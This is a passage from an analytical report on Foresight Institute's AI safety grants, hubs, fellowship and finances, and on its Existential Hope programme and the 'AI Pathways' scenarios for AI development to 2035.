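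Requiring people to turn up also means that a good applicant in Sydney or Montreal now has a weaker chance than a similar one in San Francisco. In 2024, before the hubs, $596,000 of Foresight's grants went abroad, about two-fifths of the total, though some of those researchers may live near Berlin. Foresight reduces the disadvantage a little by accepting people who visit a hub for short, intensive periods. It also has a partner hub in Cape Town, an "xNode" set up with the Cape Institute for Safe AI, and hopes that other groups will start their own. It offers suitable teams small amounts of seed money and advice on computing.

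The hubs offer "access to private compute clusters", but Foresight's calls don't state the clusters' size or who pays for them. Foresight has advertised for a part-time contractor in Berlin to maintain the systems. A modest cluster could let a small team run an open model without sending its data to a large company. Training a leading model would cost far more than Foresight has.

### The October 2026 call

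The call that closed on 31 October 2026 reaches well beyond AI safety. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* divides it into three layers:

- *Local compute* covers computers that individuals or communities own and control.
- *Coordination and accountability* covers better ways for people and AIs to work together, and independent bodies, including insurers, that would assess AI risks and give developers reasons to reduce them.
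- *AI-first science* covers automated nanotechnology, brain emulation and biology, including biostasis, the preservation of a body for possible later revival.

The first layer applies the argument for decentralisation to households. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* says that five companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing power. Researchers who rent from them may expose their data, face steep price rises or lose access. Foresight wants someone to design a cluster that an ordinary person can set up at home, with software that needs no expert knowledge. Owners might recover some of the cost by selling idle computing time, and the ideal proposal would include a business plan for selling the clusters in large numbers.

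Foresight admits that open computing power "can be dangerous in some ways" but thinks centralisation has dangers too. Home clusters would protect privacy and let some research continue if the large companies cut off access. They would do little about the 71%, because a company can add machines much faster than households can.

Grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000, with the smaller ones going to human empowerment and to insurance and governance. Foresight scores proposals on their fit with the call and on how much they could reduce existential risk from AI. It prefers capable applicants with risky ideas that could have a large effect, and wants them to use AI to do the work instead of hiring a large team. Staff read every proposal first and send the strong ones to technical advisers. Applicants may then get written questions or a short call. The process takes about three months,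 and unsuccessful applicants get no individual feedback. Applicants can also let Foresight pass their proposal to Lightcone Commons for possible extra funding.

In its 2025 request for proposals, Foresight promised at least three advisers for each proposal that passed the first stage, but its 2026 call gives no minimum number.

Grantees must release their code, data and outputs as open source. This requirement suits a design for a home computer, but the call lists no exception for results that could help an attacker. Foresight pays overheads of up to 10% of direct research costs. Many universities charge much more, so the limit keeps money in research but may deter some of them.

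The annual budget also appears to have shrunk. Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, reported a total of about $3 million a year for an earlier version of the hub programme, with typical grants of $10,000 to $100,000. Foresight had offered about $5 million in 2025, all of it for AI safety, and excluded medical research and other fields. The $3 million also had to cover longevity and nanotechnology, so spending on safety may have fallen by more than the total budget did.

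### What grantees have produced

Foresight's grantees include well-known researchers such as Dawn Song of the University of California, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the neuroscientist Ed Boyden. The institute has also funded ideas from its own book, with grants to Gernot Heiser, a leader of the seL4 project, and to OpenMined, the organisation that Andrew Trask founded to let people compute on data they can't see.

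Mark Miller is also listed, under the software company Agoric. Dean Tribble, a Foresight director, is from Agoric too. Foresight requires applicants to declare their connections to it, and reported no grants to related persons in its 2024 tax return. Still, a grant to a long-standing collaborator is weaker evidence that Foresight searches openly for neglected work than a grant to a stranger would be.

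The list names people and institutions but not results. A famous scientist's next paper is poor evidence of what a small grant achieved, because large laboratories have many funders. Christian Schroeder de Witt of Oxford, for example, is on the list and worked on the collusion experiment in *Gaming the Future*, but nothing on the list connects that experiment to Foresight's money.

A report on the state of brain emulation, published in autumn 2025, is a clearer case because the need, the funding and the result are all documented. Foresight had noticed in 2023 that the field lacked an up-to-date assessment, and it paid Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons and three co-authors to write one. The report doesn't itself advance emulation, but it helps funders judge whether emulation could arrive in time to matter.

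Inversed, which Aurélien Nicolas runs in Berlin, is at an earlier stage. It works on cryptographic identity for AI agents. When agents constantly exchange data, a recipient needs to know which agent sent it and who is responsible for it. Cryptographic signatures can show which agent sent the data, but not whether the data is true. By June 2026 Nicolas had led a discussion at the hub on how to build agents that people can trust, though this shows only that the project is active.

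Dean Thomas, a chemist in the Cronin Group at the University of Glasgow, wants to make experiments programmable. A researcher would submit a digital design, and an automated platform would run the experiment and return standardised results, which could also be used to train AI. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, chose Thomas for a programme that helps scientists turn such ideas into full research plans. Foresight had already supported him with a grant and a fellowship, which may have helped him get selected, though his selection doesn't show that the platform works.

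### The fellowship

Foresight's one-year fellowship is older than the grants and does not include research funding. Fellows get career advice and one-to-one meetings with mentors and funders, and Foresight pays for them to travel to conferences to present their work. The institute also introduces them to outside funders, but it told donors in 2023 that it would prefer to give fellows small grants itself.

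The 2023 fellows mentioned in Foresight Institute's *Foresight PitchDeck* (2023) include Logan Thrasher Collins, who was trying to emulate insect brains; Lewis Hammond, who studied cooperation among AIs; and Ghada Almashaqbeh, who was working on encryption with polymers that nobody can copy.

Foresight has published three different totals for that year without explaining the difference: 60 fellows in its year-end appeal, 76 in the pitch deck and 78 in a newsletter. The lowest figure may leave out a new group of fellows aged 13 to 21, whom the appeal describes separately. The acceptance rates also conflict. According to the appeal, Foresight accepted 30% of applicants for 2023 but could take only 9% for 2024, because applications had doubled while it had less capacity. The newsletter gives 30% as the rate for 2024.

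A rough check favours the appeal on acceptance and the higher totals on numbers. If applications doubled and the rate fell from 30% to 9%, the number of fellows should have fallen by two-fifths:

2 × (9 ÷ 30) = 0.6.

That gives about 47 fellows for 2024 if the starting number is 78, and 36 if it is 60. Foresight reported "over 40" in its tax return for 2024. If it had accepted 30% of twice as many applicants, there would have been at least 120 fellows.

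A low acceptance rate shows demand for the fellowship but doesn't measure whether it helps fellows. Foresight quotes one fellow who found that its network and prestige helped with fundraising, but Foresight chose which fellow to quote. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, and there should be enough of them given the number of rejections.

### What the accounts show

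The grants made the organisation larger. ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute* shows revenue rising from about $502,000 in 2020 to $9.36 million in 2024. Spending grew more slowly, from about $403,000 to $3.75 million.

| Year | Announced grant budget | Grants in the tax return | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No AI safety programme | $109,058 | $1.97 million |
| 2023 | $1–1.2 million a year, from August | No separate figure available | $2.62 million |
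| 2024 | $1–1.2 million | $1,468,345 | $3.75 million |
| 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million | No return available | No return available |
| 2026 | About $3 million, including science | No return available | No return available |

In 2024 Foresight gave away more than it had first announced. The return, also on Siviq, lists $778,845 in grants to American organisations. The largest research grants were $145,419 to a company called Empiriqal, $107,110 to the AI safety group FAR AI and $100,000 to the University of Pennsylvania. Two smaller payments are labelled "general purpose", including $10,000 to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Foresight Institute's *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026) put the cost of the AI safety programme at $1,521,588, slightly above the grant total. About $39,000 of the programme's cost was for management.

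The lower end of the 2025 budget was three times what Foresight had granted in 2024, and more than it had spent on everything that year. At the end of 2024 Foresight held $1.42 million reserved for AI safety, so it needed at least $3 million more from new gifts or its other reserves. Without accounts for 2025, outsiders can't tell whether it reached the target. The smaller figure for 2026 suggests that $5 million a year was hard to keep up, though Foresight may have cut the grants to pay for the hubs.

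In 2024 donors gave Foresight $4.49 million in cryptocurrency for AI safety and an endowment, nearly half the year's revenue. The tax return records almost all of it as a single contribution but doesn't name the donor, and American charities like Foresight don't have to make donors' names public. At the end of the year the endowment, which is for whole brain emulation, held $2.03 million, more than the reserve for AI safety. The auditors class it as money to spend on a stated purpose, so Foresight may not have to keep it forever, which matters if emulation has to arrive soon to be useful.

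One large donor on record, the Future of Life Institute, recommended $1 million in July 2023 (*Foresight Institute*, 2023) and added $290,000 that October, but both gifts were for Existential Hope and related work, not the AI safety grants. Foresight's events nearly covered their costs in 2024, bringing in $581,000 against $611,000 in expenses.

No outside evaluator appears to have studied what the grants, hubs or fellowship achieved. Charity Navigator's *The Foresight Institute* gives good marks for administrative practices such as having an audit committee and a record-keeping policy, but these don't show whether the grants work. Foresight already collects better evidence, since its 2025 rules required grantees to report twice a year on their spending and their progress against agreed milestones. Publishing those reports, including those from failed projects, would let outsiders judge the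 programme at very little cost.

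## The Existential Hope programme

Most of Foresight's AI grants aim to prevent harm. Its Existential Hope programme tries to get people to describe futures worth aiming for. The name comes from *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a four-page paper by two Oxford researchers, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015). They wanted a better definition of existential catastrophe, and their work on it also led them to name the opposite.

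### A definition with two directions

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is human extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord test it on a totalitarian regime that rules the Earth for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. The eruption causes the extinction, but the regime's takeover did most of the damage. Nick Bostrom's definition covers the takeover because it includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. But it is unclear whether his definition applies if people have a slight chance of escaping the regime, since the loss might not be permanent.

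Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore use expected value, the sum of each possible future's worth multiplied by its probability. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, and an "existential eucatastrophe" as one that leaves much more expected value than before. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

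Suppose the future has an expected value of 100 until a regime takes over. Humanity then has a one-in-ten chance of escaping to a future worth 100 and otherwise gets nothing, so the expected value drops to 10, which is a catastrophe. If the chance of escape disappears, the value falls from 10 to 0, which is a second catastrophe because all the remaining value is lost. If people escape, the value returns to 100, a eucatastrophe that only restores what they had lost. An event that raised the value from 100 to 300 would open up a future much better than anyone had reason to expect. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the origin of life was probably an event of this kind.

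The original 100 already includes the chance of the good event. If no future is worth less than zero, an event that lifts the value to 300 can therefore have had a probability, *p*, of at most one in three:

300 × *p* ≤ 100, so *p* ≤ 1/3.

A eucatastrophe therefore has to be something of a surprise. Steady progress that everyone expects would never count as one, however good the result.

The definitions leave a lot open. "Value" means whatever people care about, so someone who longs to live as a computer emulation and someone who dreads it could classify the same event in opposite ways. Cotton-Barratt and Ord specify objective probabilities, but nobody knows what these are for the far future. They also set no threshold for "much more". The philosopher Hilary Greaves describes a eucatastrophe as an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad (Greaves, *Concepts of existential catastrophe*).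 That suggests a size, but the size depends on whether one compares differences or ratios. The rise from 100 to 300 is a bigger change in points than the fall to 10 (200 against 90), but a smaller one in proportion, because it triples the value while the fall divides it by ten.

### From a website to a programme

Duettmann used the phrase for a website, ExistentialHope.com. When Moore (2018) reviewed it that August, it had 24 topic pages, each a public document with readings and suggested actions that anyone could comment on. One page collected Nietzsche, Sartre and other writers on meaninglessness, along with works meant to counter them. Hope meant a probability in the paper, but on the website it also meant a mood, the opposite of despair. The programme has used the word in both senses ever since.

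A May 2018 Quartz article called the Existential Hope site the website the world needs. Quartz also has a biography page for Duettmann, *Allison Duettmann*, of the kind publications give their contributors, so the praise may not have been independent. Beatrice Erkers, posting as elte (2022), later called the site "long dormant" in *What would you say gives you a feeling of existential hope* and asked for ideas while a team rebuilt it. Foresight relaunched it in late 2022, and Erkers now directs the programme.

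Duettmann and Erkers host the programme's podcast, on which guests describe a good future and how their work might lead to it. Early guests included the physicist David Deutsch. More recent episodes listed on Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* page are closer to everyday politics. For example, Audrey Tang discusses how citizens dealt with a crisis over AI deepfakes, and Genevieve Shea discusses rebuilding democracy in Poland and Hungary. The programme also supports seven of the institute's fellows each year.

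In February 2023 Foresight held an Existential Hope Day in San Francisco, with Ord among the speakers. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) contains six scenarios that the attendees wrote. In "Flying Cows", clean energy is unlimited and flying electric bicycles follow pathways over the countryside. In "Good Singularity", AI advances at the best possible speed and always in line with human values, and within ten years there are fewer wars and Congress has a higher approval rating. None of the six explains how developers got AI to follow human values, which is the hard part, though that may be too much to expect of scenarios written in a day.

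At a two-day hackathon in February 2024, participants considered scenarios in which AI soon transforms society and looked for existing or new institutions that could manage the change. Foresight had told donors that the event would prototype new institutions, but public accounts of it don't name any that resulted.

The programme's free online course, *Worldbuilding Hopeful Futures with AI*, teaches people to describe a hopeful 2035 in detail and then work backwards to the steps that could lead there. Lecturers include Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, and the historian and novelist Ada Palmer. In elte, *elteerkers's quick takes*, Erkers says the course probably offers no new concepts to people who already worry about AI. She wants it to reach newcomers, especially those without technical jobs. Participants' worlds go into an online gallery and vary in quality. One world shown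 at Existential Hope, Equilibrium, bases its healthcare on "flawless" artificial intelligence.

### The Future of Life Institute's money

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has supported the programme since 2023. It gave $1 million that year for resources and projects to help a worldwide community coordinate. A $290,000 grant from the institute also covered Foresight's "tech trees", which map the main actors and obstacles in a technical field. Together the grants equal 36% of Foresight's 2023 revenue, which Siviq lists as $3.56 million, though the money may have arrived over more than one year.

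In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced another $485,000 to expand the programme, with more participation from around the world. That brings the total to $1,775,000.

The funder, the Future of Life Institute, also promotes the results. *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* lists the course, the hackathon and Foresight's AI scenarios alongside the funder's own projects, which include a 2022 worldbuilding competition.

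### *AI Pathways*

The programme's most detailed work is *AI Pathways*, two scenarios of AI development up to 2035 that Foresight Institute released in August 2025. Linda Petrini and Erkers wrote both, drawing on interviews with experts and several rounds of comments on the drafts.

The first scenario, "Tool AI", assumes that people can get many of the benefits they expect from AGI without building it. Developers make powerful systems that are often narrow in scope and have little ability to act on their own, and people still make the decisions. Public funds own shares in AI infrastructure and fleets of robots and pay dividends to citizens, so they would have some income even if machines took their jobs.

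The second is "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. It applies arguments familiar from *Gaming the Future* to areas such as electricity and food. Communities own solar panels and batteries that earn money by trading with the grid, but can disconnect and keep running when the grid fails. Local farms supplement large-scale agriculture. One drawback in the scenario is that rich communities can afford several days of backup power, while poor ones remain vulnerable.

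Drexler's point about competition in *Engines of Creation* is a good reason to doubt the first scenario, because a company that gives its AI more freedom to act may outdo one that holds back. This competition has already begun. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, coding agents spread rapidly in early 2026, months after Foresight published the scenarios. Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute and a contributor to the Tool AI scenario, wants governments to resist this pressure. In the institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*, he calls for legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation. Tool AI probably needs all three, because restraint by a few companies would leave the market to the others.

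Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* site suggests that policymakers check how their proposals would work in each future, that researchers look for neglected questions and that funders find places where targeted money would help. It doesn't tell them which future to choose. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents the scenarios as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements.

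The later scenarios drew some useful criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader objected that batteries cost far too much to store several days of power, that farming under artificial light is inefficient, and that most scientists would rather specialise than divide their careers among universities, prediction markets and companies, as the d/acc scenario imagines. The same reader liked the dividend funds and agreed that local power systems should stay connected to the grid. These scenarios are specific enough for readers to raise such detailed objections, which "Flying Cows" was not, and that is their clearest improvement on the scenarios from 2023.

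The reader also questioned the report's statement that nearly every expert interviewed preferred Tool AI, at least for the near term. In the reader's survey of the forum, only one person in 39 had voted to ban AI agents. Erkers replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim stage that would give society time to prepare for AGI, and that they might have answered differently about a permanent arrangement. Neither group was a representative sample, and the two results are compatible, since someone can prefer tools for now without wanting to ban agents permanently.

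Foresight also worked with Metaculus, a forecasting website, to turn milestones from both scenarios into questions that stay open until 2030. It offered $5,000 for the eight best commenters. The forecasts should eventually show whether events are moving towards either scenario, but not whether the scenarios influenced those events.

### The argument over hopeful scenarios

Foresight's first argument is that survival alone does not make a future good. It announced its 2023 event as a search for "a really good outcome for the future, rather than just survival". In the paper's example, humanity survives for thousands of years under a totalitarian regime but loses most of what the future could have held. Improving the future that people survive to see also raises expected value. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving to a future worth 100, the expected value is 80. Raising the chance to 90%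 increases the expected value to 90, while making the future 25% better increases it to 100. This calculation doesn't show which is easier to do.

The second argument is about coordination. In the Future of Life Institute's *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018), the physicist Max Tegmark said that people had concentrated on making technology powerful and neglected where to steer it. People can work out what to avoid from a threat, but with a goal they can also work out what to build. Duettmann adds that constant talk of doom makes people too fatalistic to act.

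However, people agree about threats more readily than about goals. Almost everyone wants to avoid a nuclear war, but far fewer want to live in the space habitat that one group designed at the Existential Hope Day. *Gaming the Future* starts from the fact that people have never agreed on what a good future is. Foresight respects that disagreement by publishing two scenarios and endorsing neither, but it also gives up part of the coordination argument, because two futures don't give people a single goal.

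The choice of futures may also reflect the tastes of a small group. *AI Pathways* names 26 contributors, 13 for each scenario. Five of them work for Foresight, the Future of Life Institute or Metaculus, and several others are technologists who already favoured decentralisation. Cliffipedia's *Existential hope* summarises the work of the anthropologist Beth Singler, who studies existential hope and existential despair as two kinds of story told by transhumanists and people who fear an AI apocalypse. Foresight's course is free and open to anyone, and the 2026 grant is partly for widening participation, but the people who enrol in a course on hopeful AI futures are unlikely to be representative of humanity.

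Hopeful scenarios can also be wishful. The science journalist Richard Fisher argues that existential hope differs from utopian idealism because it means preparing for opportunities to improve the world. *AI Pathways* partly meets that standard by including timelines, drawbacks and forecasting questions, but the 2023 scenarios mostly don't meet it.

Some of the money and attention the programme receives might otherwise go to preventing disaster. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe the two efforts as complementary, with some people averting particular threats and others trying to make the world robust enough to cope with whatever comes. Reliable local power, for example, would help in many disasters and be useful even without one. This is a fair defence of work that makes the world more robust, but a podcast about good futures has that effect only if listeners then act.

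There is little evidence that hopeful visions of the future change what people believe or do. The Future of Life Institute points to *Star Trek* as a hopeful story that led to real inventions, but admits that technology has yet to fulfil its promise to solve the most pressing problems. Engineers inspired by the show might also have invented the same things without it. Foresight Institute reported a 30% rise in podcast listeners in 2023 without saying how many there were, and its *Existential Hope* newsletter has more than 17,000 subscribers, but these figures don't show whether anyone's beliefs or actions changed. Foresight could look for such changes by asking course participants about their views and plans before they start and again a year later.

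Positive visions of AI have become less rare since Foresight began. The Future of Life Institute published 13 scenarios, good and bad, in the same month as *AI Pathways*. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group famous for the grim scenario *AI 2027*, released "Plan A", which sets out the best course of action its members could devise. Foresight was early to call for such work, but nothing in the public record connects Plan A to Foresight's programme.
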